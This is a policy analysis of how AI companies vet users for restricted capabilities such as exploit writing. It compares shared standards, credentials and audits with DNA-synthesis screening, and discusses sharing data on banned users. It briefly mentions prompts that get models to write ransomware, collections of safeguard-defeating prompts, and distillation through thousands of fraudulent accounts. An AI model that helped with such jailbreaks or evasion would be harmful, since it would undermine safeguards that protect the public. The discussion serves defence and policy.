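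Invitation-only programmes are different because they have limited places. They aren't quite like jobs, though, because a bank can belong to several companies' programmes at once, while a person can't usually hold several full-time jobs. Suppose three AI companies each have 50 places and the same 200 organisations want one. If the companies all choose the same 50, the other 150 get no place. If each company chooses 50 independently at random, about 84 organisations get no place, and if the companies avoid any overlap, only 50 do.

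Hedden and Raghavan's own example of film awards is closer to this situation. Every ceremony has one award for best actor, but the same person can win them all. Hedden and Raghavan agree that a shared ranking would exclude more people in that case. They expect competition to limit the effect, because audiences would lose interest in ceremonies that always chose the same winner. Competition may have helped similarly when OpenAI offered support to European governments after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. It helps independent researchers less, because they bring in little revenue.

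The hiring models also leave out the danger that harmful applicants get the same extra chances. A bad hire lowers the average quality of a firm's staff, but wrongly approving one applicant could harm a great many people outside the company.

### The case for one common rule

One practical advantage of a common system, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that the cause of any discrimination may be easier to find, because investigators can examine the single ranking that decides every case. If many organisations use different methods, an unfair pattern may come from how their decisions combine, and no single organisation may be clearly responsible.

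A common vetting rule would make wrongful exclusions much easier to detect and correct. An investigator now has to match a person's applications across companies to discover that every AI company is refusing them, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that privacy rules can make such matching difficult or impossible. Under a common rule, one refusal would show that the person had no access anywhere. A successful appeal would give the person access to every company, and correcting a bad criterion would help everyone it had wrongly excluded.

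Varied rules also favour people who have the money or time to keep applying. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about job markets, where candidates facing employers with different standards can improve their prospects by sending more applications, and wealthier candidates can usually send more. A testing firm can pay an employee to apply to several AI companies. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may have time to apply to only one, so the second chances that make varied rules attractive may be of little use to the people who most need them.

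But a common rule is easier to inspect only if the companies publish it, and easier to contest only if someone has to answer appeals. OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a failed verification. If all the companies adopted a process like that, rejected applicants would have a single decision to challenge without knowing what to say against it, and no chance of being approved by another company.

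Different rules can reveal mistakes. The forum user who failed OpenAI's verification had passed Anthropic's, which suggested that nothing was wrong with the identity documents. If both companies had relied on one check, the user would have had no second result to compare it with. Such evidence helps only if a company is willing to consider it, and the other company's approval may be the mistake.

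A common rule might keep some of the benefits of separate judgements by combining them. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates whose true quality they could estimate only roughly. Firms that shared a single estimate made the worst choices, firms with separate estimates did better, and firms that shared a ranking based on the average of all the separate estimates did best. But someone would have to collect every company's evidence and pay for all the separate assessments, which removes much of the saving from having one system. The simulation measured only the quality of the people hired, so it can't show how many legitimate users a combined vetting rule would exclude.

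A common rule might also fail to improve with experience. In another of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had produced better results so far. When they all shared the same information, an early run of bad luck could lead everyone to abandon the better option and never learn of their mistake. Separate groups that didn't share results were more likely to discover, between them, which option was better.

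Vetting has the same weakness, because a company learns how people behave only after it lets them in. If every company refused researchers without an employer, none would find out whether those researchers were more likely to misuse a model. Anthropic and OpenAI can collect that evidence by admitting individuals to their lower cybersecurity tiers. This is fairly safe for code review, where they can monitor new users and withdraw access, but they can't responsibly do the same for help with a pandemic virus, because a single case of misuse could be catastrophic.

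## Proposals for a shared vetting standard

AI companies could share a vetting standard and still make many of their own decisions. They could agree on minimum criteria that each company applies to its own applicants, or they could all accept a credential that a trusted body issues after vetting someone once. They could also keep separate rules and let an outside auditor test how well each company follows its own.

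| | Common minimum criteria | Portable credential | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | An industry body or a government agency | The issuer, in agreement with the companies | Each company, unless a common standard exists |
| Who decides on an applicant | Each company | The issuer, for the part of the vetting it takes over | Each company |
| Who pays | Each company, for its own checks | Applicants, companies or a public funder | Each company for its vetting; companies or a public funder for the audit |
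| Who checks that the vetting works | The companies themselves, unless the scheme adds an audit | Whoever supervises the issuer | The auditor |

Companies that sell synthetic DNA have worked on a similar problem since 2009, and they have tried or considered all three designs.

### How DNA suppliers moved from promises to tests

DNA suppliers make genetic material to order and ship it to laboratories. Most orders are harmless, but someone could order the parts of a dangerous virus or toxin, so suppliers compare orders with databases of "sequences of concern". US guidance also asks them to confirm every customer's identity and to find out whether customers who order a sequence of concern have a legitimate use for it. AI companies ask their applicants much the same questions.

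Competing suppliers adopted a voluntary common screening protocol in 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The US health department published its own voluntary guidance a year later. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), by staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, found that the two still differed, that no law required suppliers to act on a suspicious order, and that many orders went unscreened.

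In April 2024 the White House added a financial incentive by telling researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that followed its new framework. A supplier qualified by declaring that it followed the framework. According to the Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, someone with authority at the company had to sign the declaration and renew it every year.

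That year the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) held workshops with suppliers, makers of screening software, researchers and officials. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) reported that suppliers still had no clear standard for verifying a customer's identity, more than 15 years after the common protocol. Under the White House framework, suppliers were to "assess" identity, while the health department told them to "verify" it. Suppliers also had a financial reason to avoid thorough checks, which reduce the profit on an order and can annoy the customer.

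Checking whether a customer is legitimate costs about ten times as much as screening the DNA sequence they order, according to *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a summary of a study by Acelas, Palya and colleagues. They estimated the cost at $14.04 per customer when people did all the work and $1.18 when an AI model gathered the information for a person to review. On 41 test profiles, the best model passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for human screeners. Lowering the cost of customer checks would reduce the incentive to skip them.

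On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the terms. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening and verification standards and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

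Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. But he wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. The major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market.

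DNA suppliers had a common protocol for 17 years before the government decided to test how well they applied one. AI companies might also agree on a vetting standard fairly quickly, then take much longer to find someone with the authority and money to check how well they apply it.

### Common minimum criteria

A minimum standard for AI vetting could work like this:

1. A standards body sorts restricted capabilities by how dangerous they are and decides what evidence an applicant needs for each level. This could be a government agency or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.
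2. Each company checks its own applicants against the list, at its own expense, and may ask for more.
3. Each company decides whom to approve and declares that it has met the minimum.

The table of evidence in EBRC's report could be a model for the list. Some evidence is enough by itself to show that a DNA customer is legitimate, such as registration with the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A research plan or a grant number needs other evidence to support it. The table also covers business licences, publication records and the name of the institution's biosafety officer. EBRC recommended that a body such as NIST work out how much evidence suppliers should require for each level of danger, and thought this would take one to three years.

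AI companies could apply the same idea to requests for help writing exploits. They might accept one strong proof, such as a testing accreditation, or a combination of weaker ones, such as several published findings and a reference from a software maintainer. With a reference, the independent researcher in the earlier example could qualify for help that she can't currently apply for at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

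The standard could also set the minimum too low. In the earlier illustration with one lenient company, 40% of harmful applicants gain access through at least one company. If a minimum standard halves the lenient company's rate of wrongful approval from 30% to 15% and the others stay at 5%, that share falls to 27%. But if the stricter companies relax their vetting to the minimum and also reach 15%, the share rises to 48%, which is worse than having no standard. If every company only meets the minimum, the standard reduces the share only when it keeps each company's rate of wrongful approval below about 12%.

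Stricter companies would have a reason to relax their checks, because thorough vetting costs money and turns away customers. A common standard could make weaker checks easier to defend, since a company could point out that it had met the industry's rules. To prevent this, the standard would have to forbid companies from weakening their existing checks, or start with requirements close to the strictest company's.

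Established companies and their customers could also benefit unfairly from the criteria. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the risks for DNA screening. A dispute in October raised a similar concern about AI, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill read as though the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. His criticism was about the release of dangerous models, but companies could influence vetting criteria in the same way.

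Vetting criteria can unintentionally favour established firms. If every company adopted Anthropic's one-year registration rule for small testing firms, a new firm would have nowhere to apply in its first year. It can now apply to OpenAI, whose published guide has no such requirement. Email addresses pose a similar problem. Acelas and colleagues found that the AI models missed more warning signs when checking Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal accounts. Requiring an institutional address would solve this problem by excluding many of these researchers.

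A minimum standard also doesn't affect a company that doesn't adopt it. If the lenient company in the illustration doesn't, 40% of harmful applicants still get in. The DNA policy puts pressure on suppliers through their customers, because a supplier that isn't certified loses buyers with federal life-science funding. The US government could try this with AI by requiring its contractors and grant recipients to use restricted capabilities only from companies that meet a vetting standard. That might persuade a company that wants government business, but it would matter much less to a foreign developer with few US government customers.

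Hopkins expects that US market requirements could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening for commercial reasons, but *Gene Synthesis Security* warned that US rules alone could drive customers and suppliers to countries without any. The warning seems more serious for AI, since a user can switch to a foreign model in minutes without waiting for a delivery.

Open-weight models are even harder to bring under a standard. The closest equivalent in biology is a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA inside the laboratory. The new US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that this rule applies only to new machines and that many older ones are already in use. A similar rule for open-weight models wouldn't cover copies that people have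 already downloaded, and users could remove a lock from new ones.

A customer could also split a harmful project among companies that all meet the standard. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that someone could order many short DNA fragments from different suppliers and join them. EBRC's participants had considered this danger but gave it low priority, because pooling every supplier's orders would be difficult and would threaten customers' confidentiality. AI companies would have to share information to detect a project split among them.

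### A portable credential

EBRC also considered a certificate for customers who regularly need sequences of concern. A third party would confirm that the customer does legitimate research and needs certain types of sequence. The customer could then show the certificate to a supplier, which would not have to check legitimacy itself. A group led by SecureDNA, which makes screening software, later explored the idea.

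For AI, the process might have four steps:

1. An applicant sends identity documents, evidence and a description of the work to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks them and decides which restricted capabilities the credential covers and when it expires.
3. The applicant presents the credential to an AI company, which confirms that it is genuine and still valid.
4. The company grants the matching access and monitors the applicant's use as before.

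OpenAI already pays an outside firm, Persona, to check identities and businesses, but it judges each organisation's suitability itself. A shared credential could cover only the identity check, which would save applicants some repetition and let each company make its own judgement about an applicant's purpose. If the credential also covered purpose, one approval would give an applicant access to several companies' models.

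The effect on safety depends on whether the credential is compulsory. Suppose an issuer is as accurate as each of the four original companies. If every company requires the credential and accepts it without further checks, the result is the same as under the common decision calculated earlier. Fewer harmful applicants gain access, but far more legitimate ones have no access anywhere.

An optional credential gives everyone a fifth chance at approval if they can still apply to each of the four companies. The number of legitimate people without access falls from 16 to about 3, but the share of harmful applicants who get in rises from 18.5% to 22.6%. Someone who deceives the issuer also gets access to all four companies at once. The issuer of an optional credential therefore needs to vet applicants more carefully than the companies do. If the issuer wrongly approved only 1% of harmful applicants,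 the share who get in would rise by less than one percentage point.

A shared credential would probably save the companies little money. Acelas and colleagues estimated that a manual check of a DNA customer costs $14.04. At that rate, vetting someone once instead of four times would save about $42. Reviews for exploit writing are probably more expensive, but applicants would still gain more than the companies, because they would gather their documents and wait for a decision only once.

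The issuer needs funding. If applicants pay, the fee is one more expense for independent researchers. If the AI companies pay, researchers avoid that expense, but the issuer might hesitate to apply rules that its biggest funders dislike. Public money would make the issuer more independent, although NIST's experience with DNA shows that governments don't always fund the work they assign.

Some participants in EBRC's workshops objected that a list of privileged customers would be a prime target for phishing. A stolen credential would be more valuable than a stolen account at one AI company, because it could work at several. The issuer could limit the damage by linking each credential to a physical security key, restricting it to one kind of work and making it expire after a few months. These measures would protect against some thefts but add expense and paperwork for honest users.

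Another objection was that a list could favour research groups with more money, which have biosafety offices, compliance departments and staff who can fill in forms. An AI credential could have the same bias if it rewarded accreditations and long company histories. It could also reduce the bias, because being able to apply to every developer would give richer applicants less of an advantage. Which effect is stronger would depend mainly on whether the issuer accepted combinations of weaker evidence and charged applicants according to their means.

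Because of these problems, some participants preferred a "zero trust" approach, in which suppliers give nobody a standing exemption from checks. AI developers taking this approach would examine the purpose of each dangerous project, even when the user has a credential. That seems reasonable for work on a pandemic virus, but it would poorly suit a security tester who needs help with exploits all day.

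The issuer would also have to decide whether a credential belongs to a person or an organisation. In many laboratories, a senior researcher opens an account with a DNA supplier and shares the password with students and staff. Workshop participants considered giving each person a separate login under an account that the senior researcher manages, but thought it would be extremely difficult to stop people sharing passwords. They preferred to verify the main account holder, who would be responsible for knowing who ordered what. An AI company could hold an organisation responsible in the same way. But each order from a shared DNA account has a shipping address, while someone with a shared AI login can work from anywhere.

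If several bodies issued credentials and the companies accepted them all, harmful applicants could seek out the least careful issuer, just as they can now seek out the most lenient company, and its credential would work everywhere. A single issuer would avoid this problem, but its criteria would determine who could get access at any participating company. In either case, companies outside the scheme could still approve people who can't get a credential.

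### Outside audits

A company may have strict vetting rules but apply them badly. An auditor can detect this by testing the vetting, as NIST has begun to do with DNA screening.

NIST's test set contained 1,000 short genetic sequences, half dangerous and half harmless. Its researchers proposed that a supplier should detect at least 95% of the dangerous ones and classify at least 75% of the whole set correctly. A supplier that just met both thresholds would miss 25 dangerous sequences and flag 225 harmless ones, or 45% of the harmless half. Flagging a harmless sequence usually leads only to more questions, but an audit that let an AI company refuse 45% of legitimate applicants would do very little to ensure fairness. An audit of AI vetting should therefore set separate limits for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

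The first version of NIST's test failed because it counted harmless sequences from regulated pathogens as dangerous, while the software makers had chosen not to flag them. After NIST changed the test to use clearer cases, every software maker that took part met the proposed thresholds. An auditor of AI companies would face the same difficulty with applicants such as a researcher without an employer. Until the companies agree on whether such applicants should pass, an auditor can only test whether each company follows its own rules, which may be lenient.

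An auditor might send a company 20 invented applicants with harmful purposes and fail the company if it approves four or more of them. A company that wrongly approves 30% of harmful applicants would fail about 89% of the time, one that approves 10% would fail about 13% of the time, and one that approves 5% would fail less than 2% of the time. A small audit can therefore catch a very careless company but can't reliably distinguish a good one from one that wrongly approves twice as many harmful applicants. The invented applicants would also need convincing documents, which an auditor might only be able to get with a government's help.

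The auditor should test the company's whole process. EBRC's participants wanted tests of DNA suppliers as well as the software they use, because suppliers can change the software's settings. Likewise, a test of Persona alone wouldn't reveal what OpenAI does with a doubtful result.

Most of EBRC's participants thought that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, was the best candidate to run the DNA tests. Some worried about a conflict of interest because IBBIS had developed a screening tool, but the group didn't consider this disqualifying, since the tool was free. IBBIS was looking into charging suppliers for the tests. EBRC noted that suppliers might not pay unless the industry required them to pass. The large AI companies could easily afford an audit, but if each company chose and paid its own auditor, an auditor that gave its client a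 failing result would risk losing the work.

Publishing audit results could also help attackers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for DNA screening in 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and public information to be vague enough that criminals can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. A published list of AI companies that failed an audit would show harmful applicants which companies might approve them. The auditor could instead report wrongful approvals privately to the company and a regulator, and publish the figures for wrongful refusals, which help legitimate applicants and are much less useful to criminals.

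Voluntary audits appeal most to companies that expect to pass. The most lenient company would have little reason to agree to one unless customers, insurers or a government insisted.

### What current US measures would standardise

The US government has started to set common duties for AI companies, but so far these concern the companies' models much more than their users. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

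On December 3, the companies agreed that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. They are also to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. These controls are meant to monitor whether models are aligned in critical areas and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Because the controls address what a model might do on its own, a company could meet the January deadline without changing who may use its restricted capabilities or how it checks those users.

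The wording also suggests that each company will write its own standards, so even the controls on models may differ. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. Still, the companies will soon have auditors with some access to their safety work, and adding vetting to the auditors' task would probably be easier than creating a separate audit.

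In August, the government finished a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A common test could supply the threshold that Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules lack, so that models with the same hacking ability would require the same level of vetting. The companies would still need to agree on what that vetting involved.

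Congress is considering three major bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would have models evaluated and could block dangerous ones. The bills differ in ways that affect whether they could lead to a vetting standard:

| Bill | Main power over models | How it might affect vetting |
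|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards | The standards could include user checks, if the final law allows it |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a model's release | Approval could depend on how the developer will vet users |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent verifiers, without binding federal safety standards | Verifiers might examine vetting, but without a common minimum to enforce |

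The last column describes possible uses of these powers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bills are meant to decide whether models are safe enough, and user vetting isn't among the main provisions. The SAFE AI Act looks like the best basis for a binding minimum, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If recent gaps are a guide, open-weight models would have caught up with today's restricted models by then. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could add its own vetting rules.

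These measures would also not cover some companies. The accord is voluntary and applies only to its six signatories. The original FRONTIER Act was aimed at the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a small company that hosts a powerful open-weight model can give access to applicants the large companies have refused.

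OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules on developers' transparency. It also calls on governments to make developers, hosting companies, businesses that build on AI models and their users responsible for the cybersecurity of the systems they control. If lawmakers also required hosting companies to vet users, they could close the easiest route to a strong open-weight model, though the requirement would not cover people who run the weights on their own machines.

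## How companies could share information about banned users

A vetting standard sets out what a company should check about applicants, but it doesn't give the company access to what others have already learned about them. If one company bans someone for building ransomware, that person can apply to another the next day with a genuine passport and a plausible purpose. Unless the first company shares what it knows, the second has no reason to be suspicious.

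### What one company could tell another

The first company could describe only the attack, or it could also identify the user. More revealing information generally helps the second company more but intrudes further on the user's privacy.

| What the first company shares | Example | What a second company can do with it | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical signs of an attack | The wording that got a model to write ransomware | Block the same method, whoever tries it | Usually nothing |
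| Account identifiers | Email address, phone number, internet address | Find accounts that probably belong to the same user | Contact details, and a link between the user's accounts |
| Name and identity details | Name and date of birth from a passport | Recognise a user who has changed contact details | Who the person is and which AI service they used |
| Verdict | A notice that the company has banned this person | Refuse the person without investigating | An accusation of wrongdoing |

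Technical signs also help against people nobody has caught yet. If a company learns that a particular wording gets models to write ransomware, it can block that wording for everyone. But the banned user can look for another method, so a company that wants to stop that person needs identifiers or a name.

Telling another company only that a user was banned saves that company the most work. But if it relied on the ban, it would copy any mistake the first company had made, and it might not know what the ban was for. Companies ban people for reselling access or using a service from an unsupported country, as well as for crimes. Without a stated reason, a ban for using Claude from China would look the same as a ban for writing malware.

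A company that shares technical data about banned users may identify them even if it leaves out their names. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers by examining request metadata.

### From a ban to a second decision

Suppose company A's monitoring flags an account, and a reviewer finds that its owner has been improving ransomware. Company A bans the owner and sends an intermediary a short description of the misuse, along with the account's email address, phone number and payment details. The intermediary, perhaps a non-profit, keeps the report in a secure database that approved companies can search. Company B's software finds an account with the same phone number. A reviewer there checks what the account has done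 on B's service, then restricts it, bans it or leaves it alone.

Some cases are lost at each stage of an exchange. In an example with invented figures, 100 people misuse the models of both company A and company B. Company A catches 60 of them and reports 80% of those. If company B can match half of the reports to an account and its reviewers confirm 70% of the matches, it finds about 17 of the 100 through the exchange. If names and passport details let B match 90% of the reports, it would find about 30. The example shows why companies might want the more intrusive data and how many offenders they could still miss.

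Matching fails if the user has a completely new identity. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as the company banned them. Sharing several identifiers helps, because someone who changes an email address may keep the same payment card. If each of four shared identifiers has an independent 30% chance of still being in use, the company receiving them has a 76% chance of recognising at least one.

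A match can also point to the wrong person. Phone companies reassign numbers, families share payment cards, and thousands of unrelated customers may use the same internet address. Names can be even less reliable. If company A lists 1,000 people by name and year of birth, company B might have accounts for 300 of them, but also for 500 unrelated people with the same details. B would then get 300 correct matches and 500 wrong ones. And if a banned user had passed an identity check as someone else, even a perfect match would lead to the victim.

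Even if Company B identifies a banned user correctly, it can make a bad decision if it doesn't know why Company A banned them. Company A might have banned a penetration tester because it had no proof that the client had agreed to the test, while Company B has the signed contract. Or, if the user split a project between the two companies, Company B may need Company A's description to recognise that its part of the work is harmful. A useful report therefore has to explain the misuse in some detail, which means revealing more of what the user wrote.

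### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies already have an intermediary with a narrower job, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, also says that the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies about OpenAI's threat reports. Eight months later, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the sharing worked.

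The fullest public account since then is Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from May. It names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies taking part. They can share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, including ways around their safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them
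- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

The Forum has published nothing showing that its members share lists of banned individuals or act on each other's bans. The closest it comes is to give "potential threat actors" as an example of what members may share about threats, which could mean a named person or a hacking group whose members nobody has identified. The Forum lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including "threat actor profiling" and better detection of misuse. Refusing an applicant isn't listed, though a company might argue that it follows from the listed uses.

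The Forum's definition of a threat may leave out many banned users. Someone who lies on an application to get a restricted capability has arguably gained unauthorised access to it, but someone who uses an ordinary account to plan a fraud hasn't attacked the model.

By February 2026, Frontier Model Forum members had shared improved safety protocols, security flaws, and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum said this had helped members make their models safer, but it didn't publish the number of reports or what the recipients did with them. It planned to try sharing with other leading developers. In June it still had six members, according to testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). The six did not include any Chinese developer, nor Nvidia or SpaceX, which signed the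 White House accord in September.

Companies also pass on individual tips, as OpenAI did about the Kenyan operation and Anthropic did about the life scientists' platform. But a tip reaches only the companies the sender thinks to contact.

Some proposals call for larger exchanges. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where officials would share profiles of attackers with AI developers, who would report incidents in return. In August an industry group linked to Nvidia announced plans for a separate Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for precise rules on what information such systems may hold, who may see it and how they may use it. It also warns that the systems need strong protection. A criminal who broke into a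 database of banned users could learn which accounts the companies had noticed and which they had missed.

### Sharing to stop distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. It also reported that uncertainty about antitrust law limited the exchange. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

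Companies have good reason to share information about distillation because it is hard to recognise from a single account. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, and a single request could look like ordinary work. Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, metadata and other technical traces. In some cases, other companies supported its conclusion because they had seen the same actors on their own services.

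In September, three US security agencies also recommended that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare evidence. According to NSA, CISA, and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the distillers spread their activity across several providers so that no single one would detect it. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another.

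Companies have to share such warnings quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *AI Security Priorities* recommends putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness when companies share information. This makes sense for blocking a suspicious network, but a hurried report about a person is more likely to leave out context that a second reviewer needs.

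The companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate. Distillation lets a competitor acquire a model's abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop, so stopping it protects sales. Chinese state media took the news as a sign of American anxiety about China's progress, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Anthropic itself cites security, arguing that a copied model probably won't keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. Both motives can be real, but the case is weak evidence that companies would cooperate as readily against a user who threatens the public but not their revenue.

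Measures against one group can also affect others. The reseller network with 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so a company that blocked the whole network would cut off those customers too. Anthropic tightened verification for its security research, education and start-up programmes because people had often exploited them to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest researchers now face stricter checks partly because other companies were copying Anthropic's model.

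### Why DNA suppliers rarely share

DNA suppliers have for years been able to share information through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but EBRC reported that this channel was "very rarely used". Suppliers were reluctant to give competitors information about their customers. An order can reveal what a laboratory is working on before it has published or patented anything. AI companies hold equally sensitive material, such as a security team's notes on an unrepaired flaw.

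EBRC's workshop participants discussed a central repository of worrying orders. Suppliers could use it to learn about suspicious customers and detect orders split among several companies. Participants thought suppliers might trust a body that didn't compete with them and had less authority than the police. Their candidates to run it were a national laboratory, IBBIS, and MITRE, a research organisation that provides a similar service for aviation safety. But they doubted that suppliers would hand over confidential information even to a neutral body.

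Even with a neutral body, companies could disagree about what counts as suspicious. The participants disagreed, for example, about customers who stop replying when a supplier asks why they need a dangerous sequence. Some thought these customers might be looking for a supplier that asks fewer questions, while others pointed out that they may have missed the email or lost interest. In AI vetting, an applicant might likewise abandon a form because it asks for too much paperwork. If one company reported every abandoned application and another reported only proven misuse, the repository would list innocent people alongside those who had misused AI.

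Suppliers were also unsure when to involve the police, and some worried that a reputation for reporting orders to the FBI would drive away legitimate customers. EBRC suggested that a supplier could first discuss an order with the FBI without naming the customer. Similarly, an AI company could describe a pattern of misuse to other AI companies, ask whether they had seen it, and then share account details only with those that had.

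### What online platforms achieved with Lantern

Online platforms have gone further than AI companies or DNA suppliers. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023 to help companies share information about child sexual exploitation. Lantern had 31 members at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions, according to the coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

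Lantern works much like the chain from company A to company B. Members review each case by hand before uploading information to a database that runs on Meta's ThreatExchange system, and they label the type of abuse. Other members can search the database, but they must investigate for themselves and may act only if they find a violation of their own rules. When the suspect is a minor, the Coalition shares the information only with the company directly concerned.

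In one case, Meta identified a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual abuse material. It reported him to the US centre that collects such reports and shared Discord usernames and web addresses through Lantern. Roblox used the information to find alternate accounts linked to someone it had already banned. Discord also found and banned accounts.

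In another case, information from Meta led the payment company Block to 18 accounts connected to the suspected sale of abuse material. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments without Meta's explanation of the case, because a money transfer rarely shows what someone is buying.

Members shared 983,602 pieces of information in 2025. More than half were web addresses, and most of the rest were hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a known image or video. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, were account details. Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts as a result, beyond those the original companies had already dealt with.

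That was a sharp drop from the 102,082 accounts in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, even though members shared much more information in 2025. The Coalition warns against reading too much into such changes, because reporting results is voluntary and members are still changing how they count them. But it acknowledges that members had been sharing fewer account details and that some information was out of date by the time others received it. It now encourages members to share several details about each offender and to focus on recent cases.

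These results show that sharing can lead companies to offenders they would otherwise have missed. The Coalition doesn't publish a count of false matches, so the results don't show how often sharing led companies to the wrong person.

AI companies would find a system like Lantern harder to run. Lantern's members broadly agree on what they are looking for, and a hash lets them recognise an abusive image without knowing who posted it. A hash can't reliably identify a malicious request for exploit code, because an attacker can reword it and a defender may send exactly the same one. AI companies would therefore depend more on account details, which are more intrusive to share and make up a tiny share of what Lantern's members exchange.

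Companies would also have to decide how closely the exchange should work with governments. BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights for the Coalition, notes that members promise not to accept contributions from officials and must disclose any government request for access within 14 days. But in the centre that *AI Integrity* proposes, officials would supply profiles of attackers. Those profiles could give companies intelligence they can't gather themselves, but an AI company may be unable to check a profile based on secret evidence.

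BSR also warned that legal pressure could lead Lantern's members to act automatically on whatever they receive. An AI company would face similar pressure if it had been warned about a user who later caused a disaster. Its safest course would be to refuse everyone it was warned about, so a voluntary exchange of warnings would work like a shared ban, even if the companies had never agreed to one.

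## When sharing or common refusal breaks antitrust law

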